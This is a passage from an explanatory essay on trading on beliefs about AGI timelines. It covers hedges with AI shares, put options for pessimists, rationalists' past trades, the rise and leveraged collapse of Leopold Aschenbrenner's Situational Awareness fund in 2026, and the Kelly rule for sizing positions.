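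The yearly return would be much higher if rates moved soon, but the investor has to predict when other people will change their minds. Nvidia's shareholders can also profit if AI succeeds only as an ordinary technology, which makes its shares more attractive to many believers in AGI but a poorer test of whether they are right.

### Bets and hedges

Investors can use any of these trades as a bet or a hedge. They are betting if they think the price is wrong and expect an excess return, and hedging if they accept a lower return in exchange for having money in the situations where they will need it most.

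A programmer who fears that AGI will end their career might buy $20,000 worth of shares in the company that trades at 5. The shares will be worth $52,000 if AGI arrives and $12,000 if it doesn't. With a 20 percent chance of AGI, the average is $20,000, so the programmer expects no profit. The purchase can still make sense, because the $52,000 would replace lost wages, while the $8,000 loss would come when the programmer still had a salary. It might make sense even at a price of 5.50, at which the programmer would lose 9 percent on average.

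An AI lab employee who is paid partly in shares would be adding to a risk they already carry by making the same purchase. They can hedge by owning other assets, in case AI does worse than expected.

A commenter on the appendix argued that donors who want to influence how AI develops have another reason to own AI shares. Their money will be far more useful if short timelines are right than if they are wrong, so shares that rise with AI progress can be a bargain for them at a price that is fair for everyone else. This works only if the gains come early enough to spend, which is also a problem for the bond trade.

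The people who most need a hedge may be unable to buy one. *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, says that most people own little besides their ability to earn wages, and recommends arranging insurance against machines taking most jobs well before the problem appears. If a cashier put $2,000 of savings into Nvidia and the price tripled, the resulting $6,000 would not replace a lifetime of wages.

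### Should pessimists buy put options?

In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (October 2024), Tyler Cowen challenged believers in a coming AI catastrophe to find a way to profit from falling share prices. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and many of them worry about AI. Cowen complained that they master the details of subjects from bed nets to asteroids but had never offered to learn how to make such a trade by studying finance or asking an AI. In reply to readers' objections, he advised them to keep buying put options with a small percentage of their wealth. This requires only that prices fall at some point, once other people recognize the danger.

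A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share, or a whole index, at a fixed price until a set date. The buyer pays a premium, which is lost if prices don't fall far enough. Suppose, using invented prices, that an index stands at 100 and a one-year right to sell at 80 costs 2. A pessimist with $100,000 in cash spends $2,000 a year on these puts, enough to cover $100,000 worth of shares. If the index halves within the year, the puts pay $30,000. The pessimist profits overall if this happens before the fifteenth year and loses money if it happens after that year. At this price, the puts are a good bet for anyone who thinks the yearly chance of such a crash is above 7 percent.

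AI shares might well rise before any catastrophe. Suppose the index starts at 100, gains 20 percent a year for three years and then halves. The pessimist loses the first three premiums, but the fourth year's puts, which give the right to sell at 80 percent of the higher price, pay $30,000. After subtracting $8,000 for all four years' premiums, the profit is $22,000. A single four-year put bought at the start would have paid nothing, because the index would still be at 86 after the crash, above the agreed price of 80.

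A slow decline would defeat the strategy. If the index fell by 15 percent a year for four years, it would lose almost half its value, and none of the one-year puts would pay out. Real puts also tend to cost more than they pay out on average, because their sellers want compensation for the risk of a crash. Cowen's advice therefore suits a pessimist who expects a sudden market panic, but not one who expects a gradual slide or no warning at all.

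Cowen's list of bad answers to the challenge includes the objection that owning Nvidia pays far better than betting on a fall in prices. An investor can do both. In the example where the index rises for three years and then halves, $100,000 invested in the index would end as about $86,000. Also buying puts each year to cover the whole holding would raise that to about $127,000, after subtracting the cost of the puts.

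## How people who traded on their beliefs have fared

Much of the early evidence comes from LessWrong, an online forum whose members often call themselves rationalists. They took an interest in AI years before most investors and argued about whether their beliefs should have made them rich, and a few traded on those beliefs.

### Bitcoin, the pandemic and AlphaGo

LessWrong users were discussing Bitcoin by early 2011, when one coin cost about a dollar. The blogger Scott Alexander later concluded that rationalists had mostly missed the opportunity. They had heard the case for buying early, but few bought enough to get rich. The mistake looks obvious in hindsight, partly because nobody keeps a list of the equally odd investments discussed online that became worthless.

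In February 2020, Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose earlier design for digital money influenced Bitcoin, bought put options because he expected the coronavirus to do far more damage than share prices implied. At their peak the options were worth 50 times what he had paid, and he ended up with about 10 times. The writer Richard Meadows replied that such wins are weak evidence against the efficient market hypothesis. If 1,000 people each predict ten coin flips, about one of them will get all ten right, and everyone will hear about that person. Meadows therefore wanted to see a long record. Dai had also done very well from cryptocurrency and internet domain names, which makes pure luck less likely.

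An investor who sells before a crash also has to decide when to buy back in. In the comments on *The EMH is False*, a LessWrong post from 2021, one user describes an acquaintance who sold all their shares just before the pandemic crash. A year later the acquaintance still hadn't bought back in, and so had missed a return of about 20 percent for 2020.

The post argued that rationalists had been too modest. It showed what shares in eight AI-related companies would have returned if bought in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go. Over the next five years, Nvidia rose 15-fold, its rival AMD 30-fold and Tesla 14-fold, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 doubled. An equal split among the eight would have grown more than ninefold.

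Nvidia, AMD and Tesla account for almost all of that advantage. The other five companies averaged 3.2-fold, about the same as a general technology fund. Commenters objected that cryptocurrency miners and gamers had driven demand for Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and that AMD's were barely usable for AI. If so, the biggest winner on the list rose for reasons unrelated to the belief. The author also chose the shares in 2021, knowing how they had done, so a portfolio published in 2016 would be much better evidence. Nvidia did later earn enormous profits from AI, which rewarded anyone who had bought its shares because of AI and kept them.

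The same post recommended a trade on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that it presented as very safe. A trader would buy a coin, sell short a contract that tracked its price, and collect the payments that buyers of the contract made to sellers. The author expected to earn at least 5 percent over the next month, and put the chance that a major exchange would lose customers' money over a short period below 1 percent. FTX collapsed in November 2022, about twenty months later. Someone who traded for a month and then withdrew the money would have avoided the collapse, but anyone who kept money on the exchange risked losing all of it. Part of the expected 5 percent may have been compensation for the risk of such a failure, which the author had dismissed.

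### The rise of Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked for FTX's charitable fund and then for OpenAI, made the best-known bet on short timelines. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AI was improving so steadily with more computing power that AGI was plausible by 2027. At the same time he launched a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. According to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025), its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and Aschenbrenner had invested almost all his wealth in it.

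The essay led to a trade because it forecast that AI labs would need vastly more computing power to build AGI. If that was right, companies that supplied chips, data centers and electricity would profit well before AGI arrived. Aschenbrenner said in 2024 that an investor might make 100 times their money if prices came to reflect AGI overnight. As with Chow and colleagues' bond trade, the profit depended on other investors changing their minds while money still mattered.

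In mid-2025 the fund's holdings included Intel, Broadcom, the power producer Vista and Core Scientific, a former Bitcoin miner. It also shorted companies in industries that AI might leave behind. By March 2026 it was betting heavily on power companies and Bitcoin miners, according to *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026). Bitcoin miners already have land with a large electricity supply, which is what AI data centers need most.

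The fund's filing for the first quarter of 2026 is harder to interpret. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) counted $13.68 billion of positions, of which $8.46 billion were put options on almost every major AI chip maker. Both figures count the options at the value of the shares they cover, which is much more than the fund would have paid for them. The fund may have wanted protection against a fall, or expected chip makers to do worse than its other holdings. Such filings also leave out short sales and shares listed abroad, so outsiders saw only part of the portfolio.

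The fund gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of 2025, when the S&P 500 returned about 6 percent. It gained roughly 200 percent for all of 2025, according to Varma in *Trading 000*. Barchart reported that the fund gained about 270 percent in 2026 through May and had more than $20 billion in assets, about a fifth of them in Anthropic. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, put the gain for the year at 439 percent by the end of June. The two 2026 figures imply that the fund gained about 46 percent in June alone.

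### The margin calls of July 2026

AI shares fell sharply in July as investors worried about the cost of data centers and higher borrowing costs. Ynetnews' *AI boom bet unravels*, which draws on CNBC's reporting, reports falls of more than 35 percent in Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave. The fund's short positions in software companies, which might have offset some of its losses, also lost money.

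Because the fund had borrowed to buy shares, its banks made margin calls. The fund sold shares to meet them, which pushed prices down further. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, relayed the Wall Street Journal's account of that week. Rival traders had worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, expecting the fund to be forced to sell. Aschenbrenner tried to raise $3.5 billion by selling part of the Anthropic stake, but the deal fell through. Before markets opened on 30 July, Ken Griffin's hedge fund firm Citadel bought most of the public portfolio for more than 10 percent below market prices.

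Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) reported in the Journal, in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, that Citadel took only the shares the fund had bought with borrowed money. The fund repaid its lenders and kept its Anthropic stake. Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost 67 percent in July but was still up 80 percent for the year. Two years earlier, according to 76research, he had said that "not blowing up is task number one and two."

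Reports conflict about how large the fund was. CNBC gave peak assets of $45 billion, while the Journal's first report and the Financial Times said more than $20 billion. About $10 billion remained after the sale. If the fund lost 67 percent and nobody added or withdrew money, it started July with about $30 billion. The $45 billion may include shares bought with borrowed money, though Roytburg describes it as capital. Calcalist cites a Reuters report that the 67 percent loss applied only to a public portfolio of about $16 billion. A loss on the whole fund fits the returns better, since a fund that gains 439 percent and then loses 67 percent is up 78 percent, close to the 80 percent in the letter.

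The fund's leverage is also unclear. Roytburg puts it at three to four times but explains this as three to four borrowed dollars for each dollar of capital, which would make total positions four to five times capital. Both figures look too high for the fund as a whole, because with leverage of three, a 35 percent fall in its shares would have wiped out its capital. A 67 percent loss suggests overall leverage nearer two, perhaps because the fund had borrowed heavily against its public shares but not against its Anthropic stake.

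### Who made money

Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* cites a later investor letter, which the Journal reviewed, showing that the fund lost 65 percent after fees in the third quarter but was up 88.5 percent for the year through September. An investment of $100 at the start of 2026 was therefore worth $188.50 at the end of September and 188.50 / 0.35 = $539 at the end of June. The June value is a gain of about 440 percent, which matches the Financial Times figure.

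How investors fared depended almost entirely on when they joined:

| $100 invested at the start of | Value at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | about $565 |
| January 2026 | $188.50 |
| June 2026 | about $51 |
| July 2026 | $35 |

An investor in the last row needs a gain of 186 percent to break even. Much of the fund's money probably arrived late, because it managed about $1.5 billion in October 2025, and returns alone would have turned that into at most about $16 billion by the end of June 2026, less than any of the reported totals. Professional investors lost money too. Fortune (2026) reported that the trading firm Jane Street, which had put money into the fund, told lenders about its own losses while refinancing its debt. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has since subpoenaed banks about the fund's trading, according to Fortune (2026), though such an inquiry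 doesn't imply wrongdoing.

The fund started buying public shares again in September. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, based on CNBC's reporting, lists a stake of more than $440 million in the data center company SharonAI at the end of that month. SharonAI's shares fell 58 percent in October. If the fund kept the whole stake, it lost about $255 million, or roughly 2.5 percent of its $10 billion, but outsiders don't know whether it kept the stake. It also held options on other AI companies whose shares fell.

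In July, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund no longer borrowed to invest. By November he was talking with banks about using leverage again and considering raising new money in 2027, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. He had not settled on either plan. The fund was also looking for a chief risk officer and had about 30 employees, up from eight in June.

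### How much to bet on a correct belief

An investor can be right about an asset and still go broke by buying too much of it. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, gives the position that makes wealth grow fastest over the long run. Write μ for how much an asset is expected to return each year above the interest rate, σ for its volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly returns) and f for the position as a multiple of the investor's capital. Wealth then grows faster than cash by roughly

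growth = fμ − f²σ²/2

Doubling the position doubles the first term, the gain from being right, but quadruples the second, the loss from volatility. Growth is highest when f = μ/σ².

Suppose AI shares will beat cash by 20 percentage points a year on average, with volatility of 50 percent. The position that maximizes long-run growth is 0.2/0.5² = 0.8 of the investor's capital, which grows about 8 percent a year faster than cash. At 1.6 times capital, the advantage over cash disappears. At 3 times, the investor's wealth typically shrinks by about 41 percent a year relative to cash, even though the belief about the shares is correct.

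Leverage can turn a gain into a loss. A share that rises 70 percent one year and falls 30 percent the next has an average yearly return of 20 percent and turns $100 into $119. With leverage of three at the start of each year, and ignoring interest, the investor gains 210 percent in the first year and loses 90 percent in the second, so the $100 becomes $310 and then $31.

The rule is only as good as the estimates an investor puts into it. If the shares will really beat cash by only 10 points a year, a position of 0.8 grows no faster than cash. Leverage of three is the best choice at this volatility only if the shares will beat cash by 75 points a year. Someone who confidently expected a 100-fold gain within five years was expecting even more than that, so the rule wouldn't have kept their leverage below three. It also ignores margin calls and the discount on a forced sale, which are both reasons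 to hold less.

Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, attributes the fund's collapse to conviction. He argues that the investment industry treats conviction as a virtue, but that it leads managers to concentrate their holdings and borrow until one bad month can ruin them (Knab 2026, *Damodaran on Situational Awareness*). In terms of the Kelly rule, a manager with great conviction overestimates μ, underestimates σ, or both, and either error makes the position larger.

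### Skill, luck and forced selling

Damodaran also thinks a two-year record proves little. With the numbers above, the average return over two years has a standard error of 35 percentage points, so luck could easily hide a real advantage of 20 points or create the appearance of one. It would take 25 years for that advantage to be two standard errors above zero. Leverage doesn't shorten that time, because it multiplies the advantage and the noise equally. Holding many AI shares doesn't help much either when they rise and fall together.

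The fund's individual trades are mixed evidence of skill. It disclosed about $459 million in Intel call options early in 2025, and Intel's shares later rose after the US government and Nvidia bought stakes in the company. A view about AGI timelines would not obviously have predicted either purchase. The fund's reaction to the Chinese company DeepSeek is better evidence. Aschenbrenner and the fund's research director, Carl Shulman, had already been following DeepSeek's work when its cheap R1 model frightened investors in January 2025, and they bought while others sold, according to Graham Duncan, who advises the fund and has money in it.

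The accuracy of the essay's forecasts doesn't depend on leverage. Dubach checked them in May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had held up, including that models would use more computing power while answering and that electricity rather than chips would limit American data centers. Aschenbrenner's political forecasts did worse. Freely downloadable models have stayed within months of the best ones, though he expected them to fall far behind, and AI revenue grew more slowly than he predicted. His forecast of AGI by 2027 is still open.

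The electricity forecast is probably the best evidence that investors had missed something. Aschenbrenner published it in June 2024, and the fund then made money from power and data center companies. Under the semi-strong form of the EMH, share prices should already have reflected a forecast that anyone could read. But because of the joint hypothesis problem, we can't rule out that the gains were a normal reward for the risk of owning shares that can lose a third of their value in a month.

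Borrowing could account for much of the fund's 439 percent gain in the first half of 2026. Ignoring interest and daily swings, the shares it held would have needed to rise by roughly 130 percent if it had kept its leverage at two, or by about 75 percent if it had kept it at three. Either rise is still very large, and choosing the right part of the AI industry may have taken insight, but any investor who borrowed to buy the same shares would have done about as well.

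Some commentators blame the July collapse on the fund's financing rather than its thesis. Varma argues that being right about AI doesn't satisfy a bank that wants more collateral. This view resembles Shleifer and Vishny's account of traders who run out of capital before prices correct, and events after the sale partly support it. Shares in the fund's portfolio rose once news of the sale came out, and the flagship fund of Citadel, the buyer, gained 5.9 percent, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book*.

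The rebound suggests that forced selling had pushed prices too low in late July. It doesn't show that prices were too low in June, when they had already risen enormously and small investors were copying the fund's disclosed trades. In October, Nebius fell another 35 percent and the Bitcoin miner IREN fell 41 percent, though Aschenbrenner was not being forced to sell. The fund's collapse can also be explained without AGI. Semafor compared it to that of Archegos, an investment firm that failed in 2021 after borrowing heavily to buy shares in a few companies.

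A combination of these explanations fits the evidence best. Aschenbrenner seems to have understood what AI companies would need to buy earlier than most investors did. Leverage made the gains from this forecast extraordinary, but then nearly caused the fund to collapse. The fund kept its Anthropic stake through July, and the stake was worth an estimated $5 billion shortly before Anthropic went public in November. Aschenbrenner could wait for the public offering because the fund had raised enough cash elsewhere to repay its banks.
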